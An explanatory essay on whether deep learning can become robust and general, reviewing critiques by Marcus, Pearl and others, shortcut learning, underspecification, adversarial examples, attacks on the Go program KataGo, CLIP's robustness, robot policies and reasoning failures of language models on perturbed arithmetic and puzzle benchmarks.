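# Can deep learning become robust and general? Brittleness, causal models and knowledge bases

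## The terms of the dispute and the positions in it

Deep learning, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence, fits a large network of simple numerical units to examples instead of having engineers write out the rules. It has produced working speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots, but these systems also fail in ways that surprise the people who rely on them. A system that does very well on material like its training examples can fail badly on material that looks almost the same to a person. Researchers disagree about how to fix this. Some expect that more data and computing power, funded by commercial money, will lead the technique to general reasoning. Others hold that networks lack something that examples alone do not supply, usually a grasp of cause and effect or a store of explicit knowledge, which engineers will have to build in or attach.

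### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. "Deep" refers to the number of layers and has nothing to do with depth of understanding. In the simplest setting, the one that Vicente (2019), in *The many faces of deep learning*, uses to explain the field, the trainers have k examples, each of which pairs an input x (a photograph, say) with the right output y (the label "cat"). If f(x) is the network's output for x, training looks for weights that make the average error small:

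(1/k) · [E(f(x₁), y₁) + … + E(f(xₖ), yₖ)]

Here E measures how far an output lies from the right one. An algorithm called backpropagation computes, for every weight, how E would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers E, and repeats the process many times. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained in the same way on text, where the input is a passage and the right output is the next word or piece of a word.

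The formula covers no inputs beyond the k examples. Vicente points out that mathematicians have hardly any guarantees about how a trained network will perform in real use, because nobody can describe real data precisely enough to prove them.

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a small 1998 experiment by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. A network was trained to copy binary numbers, but its training examples included only even numbers, which end in 0. It copies new even numbers such as 1110 correctly, but given 0011, it typically returns 0010. Because the last digit of every correct answer was 0, the output unit for that digit learned to output 0 whatever the input. The last input digit was also always 0, so the weights leading from it never affected the error and training did not adjust them. A person sees the rule "copy the input"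 after four examples, but the network learned a different rule that fitted the training examples equally well. Odd numbers lie outside its training distribution, the range of conditions its examples came from. A difference between those conditions and the ones a system meets in use is called distribution shift.

The failure depends on the network's design. A network that applied the same weights at every digit position, trained on the same examples, would copy the last digit too. What designers build in before training can matter as much as the data, and a good part of the dispute is about how much they should build in.

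### Narrow, shallow, brittle, robust, general

Participants use these five words loosely, so it helps to fix them.

A narrow system does one task. For example, a chess program that beats every human player may still need extensive retraining to play on a board of a different size.

A shallow system relies on surface regularities that happen to accompany the right answer. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Forbus describes reading-comprehension programs that sometimes did almost as well on multiple-choice tests without the questions as with them.

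A system is brittle if it performs much worse after a change that leaves the task the same for a competent person. In one of Forbus's examples, a vision system mistook a stop sign with a few small patches stuck on it for a speed limit sign.

A system is robust if it still performs well under such changes. For example, a person who learned to drive in summer still stops at a stop sign half covered in snow.

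General reasoning means drawing correct conclusions in unfamiliar domains and combinations, without new training for each. For example, a camper who has lost the tent pegs ties the ropes to rocks. Marcus gives the example of the Apollo 13 crew and engineers, who had to improvise an air filter on a damaged spacecraft while the oxygen ran down.

Narrowness and brittleness are different properties, though they are easily confused. A pocket calculator is narrow but robust, while a chatbot can cover almost every subject and still fail when someone rewords a question. Marcus calls this brittle kind of intelligence "pointillistic", meaning that it works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same.

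The critics find that deep learning lacks causal models and knowledge bases. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle's position and storms are correlated in weather records. A causal model makes both depend on the pressure, so it correctly predicts that pushing the needle down with a finger will not make it rain. A knowledge base is a store of explicit facts and rules that people can inspect, query and edit. Many knowledge bases, known as knowledge graphs, store their facts as entities joined by named relations. According to Forbus, Google's knowledge graph held 70 billion facts about more than a billion entities and was used in web search. Forbus adds that the knowledge graphs companies use rarely contain general rules from which a program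 could derive new conclusions.

### An older charge, against hand-written programs

In the 1980s, the programs criticized as brittle were expert systems, which did not learn. They consisted of if-then rules that programmers wrote after questioning specialists. They often worked well, and in *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) attributed this success in many cases to the systems' narrow focus.

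In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Within that domain, MYCIN outscored practising physicians and matched specialists. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. When a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea, the patient would most likely have died of it long before the course ended.

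Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, gave the best-known description of this pattern. Expert systems operate on a high plateau of competence until they reach the edge of what they know, and then their performance drops off a cliff. People also do worse beyond the edge of their expertise, but their plateau is wider and the drop is gentler because they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, then an analogy with leaking pipes, and then try switching the circuit off and on. A program for diagnosing skin disease has no general knowledge to fall back on, so it might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots on its body.

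Their preferred remedy was to add an enormous amount of everyday knowledge. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) had already announced a ten-year project to write this knowledge down by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that the idea behind the project was still a hypothesis. They had much better evidence that specialised knowledge makes programs competent than that broad knowledge would stop programs from failing in unexpected situations.

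John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, instead proposed learning as the cure for brittleness. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, quotes a 1986 claim by Holland and his co-authors that their rule-based systems would perform and learn without the brittleness of most expert systems. A program of this type starts with random if-then rules, some of them with wildcards so that one rule covers many situations. Rules that match the current situation compete to act. The winner receives any reward from the environment and passes a share back to the earlier rules that led to it, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the successful ones. As Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain, Holland expected broad default rules to cover the general case and specialised ones the exceptions, with untried rules in reserve for novel circumstances. However, Bull reports that Holland's full system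 was complicated and that researchers had difficulty getting it to perform as intended.

The first people to worry about brittleness were looking at systems made entirely of explicit knowledge, and one proposed fix was to let the machine learn. This complicates the case for now fixing learned systems with explicit knowledge, though critics of deep learning can reply, as Lenat did, that expert systems had far too little knowledge and the wrong sort. MYCIN also failed at the edge of its subject, where a sensible user might expect trouble, while image classifiers can fail well within theirs. In an experiment by Michael Alcorn and colleagues that Marcus cites, a network mistook a school bus lying on its side for a snowplow.

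### The critics of deep learning

Marcus made this charge against deep learning in November 2012, just as the technique was taking off. He wrote that it had no way of representing causal relationships, such as those between diseases and their symptoms, and no obvious way of performing logical inferences. He expected it to struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling" and thought it was a long way from using abstract knowledge about what objects are and what they are for. When he reprinted the passage six years later in an essay for the science magazine Nautilus, he also insisted that he had never wanted to abandon deep learning, but to use it as one component among several.

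In January 2018 he expanded the case to ten limitations in the paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. *Deep learning - deeper flaws?*, a blog post from the same year, summarises them. He argued that deep learning needs thousands of examples to learn what a person can learn from a definition, transfers poorly when a task changes slightly, cannot distinguish causation from correlation, has no good way to incorporate existing knowledge such as the laws of physics, and depends on the world being largely stable. He also argued that it handles hierarchical structure and open-ended inference poorly, and that its systems are opaque, easy to fool and difficult to engineer with.

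In his 2020 paper, he turns the complaints into a programme with four parts: a hybrid architecture that joins networks to symbols, large-scale knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), reasoning over that knowledge, and cognitive models. By cognitive models he means internal records of who and what is in a situation, which the system updates as things change. To show why these matter, he prompted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a story about clothes dropped at the dry cleaners and not yet picked up. Asked where the clothes were, the model continued "at my mom's house". The answer is correctly a place, but it is the wrong place, because nothing in the system had kept track of the clothes.

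GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and its mistakes are poor evidence about later models. But Marcus made a prediction about later systems too. He said that systems that do not reason over detailed, structured models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", right some of the time but never dependable. This is hard to test because it requires deciding what counts as such a model. By symbol manipulation Marcus means operations over variables. For example, from "P implies Q" and "not Q" one may infer "not P", whatever P and Q stand for. He has argued since 2001 that neuron-like units could implement such operations, and that the networks that succeeded in explaining human language were the ones that did. If a large network turned out to have formed variables and world models during training, he could claim that as confirmation. Good test scores alone therefore cannot settle the dispute,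 and researchers must also examine what the network computes internally.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, makes the narrower charge that deep learning is curve fitting. A network fits a function to data and so captures which things go together. *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* summarizes his argument that these associations do not determine what would happen if somebody acted, because an action overrides the causes that were operating when the data were collected. On this view, the gap is logical, so a larger dataset of the same kind does not help, and only causal assumptions or a different kind of data can close it.

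Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman reached a similar conclusion from research on children. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), they argued that machines should build causal models that explain the world, whereas most systems of the time recognised patterns in it. They wanted learning to build on intuitive physics (objects persist and do not pass through one another) and intuitive psychology (other people have goals and beliefs), as it seems to in infants.

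### The replies

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most associated with deep learning, saw no such wall in 2015. They concluded in a survey of the field in *Nature* that new paradigms should replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors, which are lists of numbers. Hinton went further in a talk at Stanford that year, comparing belief in reasoning with formal symbols to the old belief that light needs an ether to travel through. This account comes from Marcus, who was in the room but is hardly neutral. He recalls Hinton offering no real argument, only a suggestion for mapping hierarchies of symbols onto vectors, which Marcus thought would implement symbols rather than abolish them.

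Among deep learning's other defenders, Andrew Ng, who has led AI groups at Google and Baidu, suggested in 2016 that AI could now or soon do any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued from the field's history that methods relying on sheer computation beat those relying on human knowledge. Tom Dietterich, a founder of machine learning, observed that nobody had established the limits of deep learning. Marcus grants that there are no formal proofs of a limit, but argues that a long record of failures in reasoning and language is still evidence of one.

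Bengio's position had shifted by 2018, when he told an interviewer that he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning, learning causality and exploring the world for information. A year later he and his colleagues wrote that machine learning methods seem weak at generalising beyond the training distribution. This conceded most of the critics' diagnosis, but Bengio did not accept that the missing abilities must come from outside the network. One of his proposals was to have networks discover causal relationships from the way data change when conditions change. Marcus was sympathetic to this work but doubted that it would be enough.

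### Four claims to test separately

All these statements date from 2012 to 2020, before the language models now in use. The question contains four claims that different evidence bears on, though these writers often argue as if all four must be true or false together.

1. Learned systems are brittle. To test this, researchers change the conditions, leave the task alone, and measure how much performance falls, ideally next to people who face the same change.
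2. Commercial pressure will cure the brittleness. Companies have good reason to fix failures that cost them customers. The open matter is whether the repairs reach rare and unfamiliar cases, or only the ones that somebody has complained about.
3. Causal structure and explicit knowledge are what is missing. The proper test supplies one of them, holds the rest of the system fixed and checks whether the brittleness shrinks.
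4. Networks can acquire these things, either because engineers attach them or because training produces them. The evidence here comes from combined systems and from studies of what trained networks represent internally.

Marcus accepts that learned systems are brittle, blames missing knowledge and models, and wants engineers to add both. He noted in 2018 that companies had spent billions of dollars without solving reasoning or language comprehension. Bengio shares much of the diagnosis but favors training as the remedy. One can also consistently believe that networks are brittle and that a lack of causal models has little to do with it. For example, sharing weights across the digits would have fixed the network that could not copy odd numbers, without a causal model or any stored facts.

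## How learned systems fail when conditions change

The digit-copying network of 1998 ignored the last digit because doing so did not increase its error on any training example. Much larger networks fail for related reasons. Training compares possible rules only by their average error on the training examples, and a rule that fails on other data can have a lower error on those examples than one that would have kept working.

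### Why training picks the wrong cue

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and half of the photographs show each animal. The animal's shape identifies it correctly 80% of the time everywhere, since some photographs are dark or show only a flank. The background does so 95% of the time in the training photographs, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. But the people who later use the network photograph many cows on beaches and camels in green paddocks, and there the background gives the right answer only 10% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

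On the training photographs, the shape rule is wrong 20% of the time and the background rule 5%, so a learner limited to one cue relies on the background. In use, its accuracy falls from 95% to 10%, which is worse than tossing a coin, while the shape rule would have stayed at 80%.

Letting the learner combine the cues does not help. If their errors are independent, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of training photographs, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When the cues disagree, the background is therefore right almost five times as often as the shape, so the best combined rule always follows the background. When they agree, the rule gives the answer they share, so its answers are always the same as those from the background alone.

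More photographs from the same places do not help either, because the background stays 95% accurate and the other cue 80% accurate however many there are. Photographs from other places help if they make up a large enough share of the training set. If a fraction p of the set came from the conditions of use, the background's accuracy in training would be 0.95 − 0.85p, which drops below 80% once p passes about 18%. Below that share, the learner still relies on the background unless its designers change the training objective. Invariance training, for example, aims to find cues whose accuracy stays the same from place to place.

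### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule like "grass means cow" a shortcut. Such a rule does well on test data that resemble the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. The usual way of testing hides this failure because researchers split one set of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test photographs contain the same grass and sand in the same proportions.

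In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on images of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with this layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Training on more images with this layout could not have singled out the rule the designers wanted. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have learned to rely on position in this way.

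Real data contain shortcuts that nobody put there deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, recognising the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well. Animals also use shortcuts. In one experiment, rats appeared to distinguish subtle shades of colour on the walls of a maze, until researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint.

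Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much worse a network identifies animals in unfamiliar places. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, so the background hardly changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the scene. They trained the network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and at nine new sites. It misidentified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, though the new sites were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species.

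Background explains only part of the gap between familiar and new sites. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap halved, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double. Cropping does not remove differences between sites in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. Beery and colleagues left the harder problem of moving to a new region for later work. Researchers were still working on it in January 2026, when *WildIng* tested a recognition model on these photographs and on others from the African savanna.

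### Networks with equal scores

In the cow example, the wrong rule scores higher than the right one on the training data, while in the stars and moons example the two score the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that ties like this are very common and deserve separate treatment. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on the ordinary test. Arbitrary details then determine which network the developers get.

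To show this, researchers trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the starting weights. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the test photographs were heavily pixelated, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary score barely predicted its score on the distorted photographs. On average, two of these networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

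D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. It did far better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated pictures and 52.0% on ObjectNet, where the smaller network averaged 25.9%. But copies of the larger network also differed much more from one another on these tests than on the ordinary test.

They found the same thing in a system meant for clinics that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on pictures from the four types of camera used in training, but behaved quite differently on a fifth type. Only 287 pictures came from the fifth type, so some extra variation was expected, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not account for all of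 it (p = 0.007).

This kind of failure should be easier to fix. In the cow example, a network that avoids relying on the background scores 80% in training instead of 95%. In an underspecified problem, some networks with equally good scores may be more robust than others. Developers can look for them by testing candidates under changed conditions, but only for changes they have thought of.

### Adversarial examples

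So far the conditions have changed by accident. An attacker can instead search for the change that does the most damage, and this search turns out to be easy. The fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇x L)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and L is the network's error on it. The gradient ∇x L gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the error would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation computes it as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero, and ε is a small number that sets how far each pixel moves. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon"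 after a change too small for a person to notice.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. For example, a simple network might multiply each of 150,000 pixel values, ranging from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01 and add up the results. If an attack changes each value by 0.01, each pixel changes the total by only 0.0001. But the attack raises or lowers each value so that all these contributions have the same sign, and the total moves by 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.04. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that real networks, despite their non-linear units, behave enough like this sum for the attack to work. One network in its tests misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

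*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network gives weight to such faint patterns because they predict the right label very well in ordinary data. People do not perceive these patterns, and a slight change to the image can reverse them.

Their evidence comes from two experiments, summarised in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). In the first, they altered pictures until a network misread them, then labelled each one with the mistaken answer. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now took for a cat was labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A second network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs well. It could have learned this only from the faint patterns, so photographs of real cats must contain them too. In the second experiment, they removed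 these patterns from the training data. The resulting networks withstood attacks better but were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, these features differ from the grass behind the cow, which stops predicting cows when the location changes. The faint patterns keep working in new photographs until somebody tampers with them, so more data of the same kind would not train a network to ignore them. The theory also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns. But it does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

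Defences have mostly worked only until attackers found a way around them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of defended models, describes this cycle. Developers countered one-step attacks with adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Attackers responded with multi-step attacks, other researchers developed a new defence, and attackers broke that too.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

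The board game Go is a good test of whether this weakness disappears once a network becomes good enough at its task, because Go programs are far better than any person and train against an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing itself. They trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and in the game it could only make legal moves.

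The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

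The second attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. KataGo normally searches possible continuations before it moves, and the amount of search is counted in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it is not a better player than KataGo. One author, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

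From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even at only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained for longer on ring positions. They also trained their own copy over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. Finally, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

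| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Exploits a rule on repeated positions | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
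| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But the defended programs learned to handle particular rings without learning to handle rings in general. People see only slight differences between the variants and find them equally easy to defend against.

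KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network judges whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. But the transformer was also defeated, which counts against blaming the convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never explore such positions. Critics of deep learning can reasonably point out that KataGo lacks a concept that amateurs learn quickly. The experiments don't show that a causal model or a knowledge base would have provided that concept, because none of the defences added either one.

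### Whether broader data is the cure

The best evidence that ordinary training can reduce brittleness comes from CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP was trained on a very large collection of captioned images and can sort pictures into categories without training on labelled examples of those categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven collections that differ from it was up to 75% smaller for CLIP than for networks trained on ImageNet. Networks that score higher on ImageNet usually score higher on the other collections too, but CLIP did much better on them than its ImageNet score would predict.

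CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes the dispute over which of them made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style networks with ordinary classifiers trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The captions made hardly any difference, as both kinds lost accuracy at about the same rate when conditions changed. Neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. These results suggest that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its training images.

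But broad data could help in two ways. It could break up misleading associations, as photographs from other places do in the cow example once they pass 18% of the training set. Or the collection could be so large that it already contains near copies of the test pictures, in which case CLIP was never really tested under unfamiliar conditions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second explanation by removing every training image that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's own images do, then training again. Accuracy did not fall significantly, and the networks remained far more robust than ImageNet-trained ones with similar scores on ordinary test pictures.

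That result shows that close matches can't be the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that CLIP can handle kinds of pictures it has never seen, because a web-scale training set can cover the same general conditions as the test pictures without containing a picture especially close to any of them.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives two more reasons for caution. CLIP loses part of its robustness advantage when developers train it further on ImageNet. And when researchers used a different photograph collection instead of ImageNet as the baseline, no network was significantly more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's lead may therefore be due to how closely the other networks had been fitted to ImageNet.

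### Robots in unseen scenes

The same problem is more serious in robots, because a misread scene leads to a wrong movement. In *CSWAM* (September 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied networks that learn from demonstrations to control robot arms. They started from FastWAM, an existing system that learns to predict future video along with the robot's actions, and trained it on 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated two-armed tasks in tidy scenes. It succeeded 76.68% of the time in such scenes, but only 10.16% when the simulator randomised them.

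The paper's own system, CSWAM, adds a second visual network, pretrained on video to track how a scene changes more than its surface appearance. It also receives several past frames, while FastWAM receives only the present one. In the randomised scenes, CSWAM succeeded 45.18% of the time. "Causal" in its full name means that the system uses only present and past observations when it acts. It contains no explicit model of causes and effects of the kind Pearl has in mind.

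Both systems had first trained on 5,000 hours of robot data. Without that training, success rates in the randomised scenes were 1.82% for FastWAM and 9.36% for CSWAM. The new design and the extra data each added about eight percentage points alone, but together they added 43. On real robots that sorted toys and folded towels, with changed surroundings and sometimes changed lighting, tabletops and objects, average success rose from 27.5% to 70.0%. The robot tests covered only these two tasks, in 240 trials, all run by the system's developers, most of whom work for the appliance maker Midea.

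Broader training data made the largest difference. Adding 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes to the training set almost eliminated the gap, with CSWAM succeeding 94.7% of the time in tidy scenes and 94.3% in randomised ones. A simulator can produce such demonstrations easily, but Liu and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect them on real robots for every background and object a robot might encounter.

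## Failures of reasoning in language models and agents

A language model may fail when a question is reworded, a sentence is added or a familiar problem is made longer, much as a robot trained in tidy scenes can fail when the table is cluttered. Language models write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, have more opportunity to catch such mistakes. Agents are language models connected to tools such as web browsers and databases, so their mistakes can lead to wrong actions.

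### Three explanations for a wrong answer

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the ability the question requires. Or it may have the ability but use it unreliably, like a person who can add but makes a mistake somewhere in a column of 300 figures. The test may also be faulty, because a question is ambiguous, has no solution or has a wrong answer in the key.

Researchers can often tell which explanation fits a failure. A model that lacks an ability should fail on nearly every attempt, under any wording. If it succeeds on some attempts, or on short versions of the task, it has the ability in some form but does not use it reliably. Someone has to solve the questions independently to find out whether the test itself is faulty.

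Engineers can often work around unreliable use of an ability with repeated attempts and checks, but these help little if the ability is absent. Critics who say that networks need causal models or explicit knowledge are mostly claiming that an ability is missing, so evidence of unreliable use supports their claim less directly.

### School arithmetic with an extra sentence

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems that developers have long used to compare language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them. They kept the numbers in roughly the original range so that harder arithmetic would not explain a lower score.

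They also made a version with an irrelevant clause in each question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
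|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the strongest models' scores, but many smaller models lost more. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. But they judged the drops statistically significant by treating the score on the original 100 questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that 100 questions are a small sample, and that the drops are no longer significant once the calculation allows for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this follows from the objectors' assumptions. A score of 96%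 on 100 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points, so o1-preview's fall of 3.3 points is weak evidence of a real decline.

Extra relevant clauses make a problem harder for people too, so the lower scores on those problems are not a sign of brittleness. An irrelevant clause does not change the solution, yet adding one lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and Gemma 2 9B's by 57, far more than sampling error could explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The mistakes do look like shortcuts, because school problems seldom contain a number that the solution does not need. Using every number therefore works on nearly all of them, much as grass predicts cows. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. This did not help one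 group of models, but some models that were weaker overall improved considerably, which suggests that they were already able to ignore the clause but had not done so.

Some of the questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The answer key does not account for the donation, but o1-preview subtracted the donated items before comparing costs. A person might well do the same, because the word "if" suggests that the donation matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models' performance with what they would expect from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, not with real children's scores.

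These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, lost only about half as many points to the irrelevant clause as GPT-4o, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the test that pairs each irrelevant clause with a control, a filler clause that contains the same numbers in a purely descriptive setting. If a model does worse with the irrelevant clause than with the filler, the remaining explanation is how it interprets the clause, because the filler adds the same length and numbers. The paper also reports a manual check of a sample of the questions to confirm that the added clause did not change the answer.

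### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at every size and checked each move with a simulator.

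On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. As puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more intermediate steps until they neared that size, then wrote fewer, although most were well short of their token limits.

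Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same sizes as before. The point of failure was also erratic. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but fewer than 50 into the twelve-disk one. On the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it failed after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river crossings in training because these are rare on the web. They conclude that these models do not develop general problem-solving abilities.

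The best-known reply to the Apple paper is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which the language model Claude Opus wrote. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses the reply as an error-ridden joke and defends the Apple paper, citing a robot with a symbolic planner that solved the Tower of Hanoi better than purely neural robots did. The reply contained errors, some of which Lawsen corrected, but its objections need answering regardless of who wrote them.

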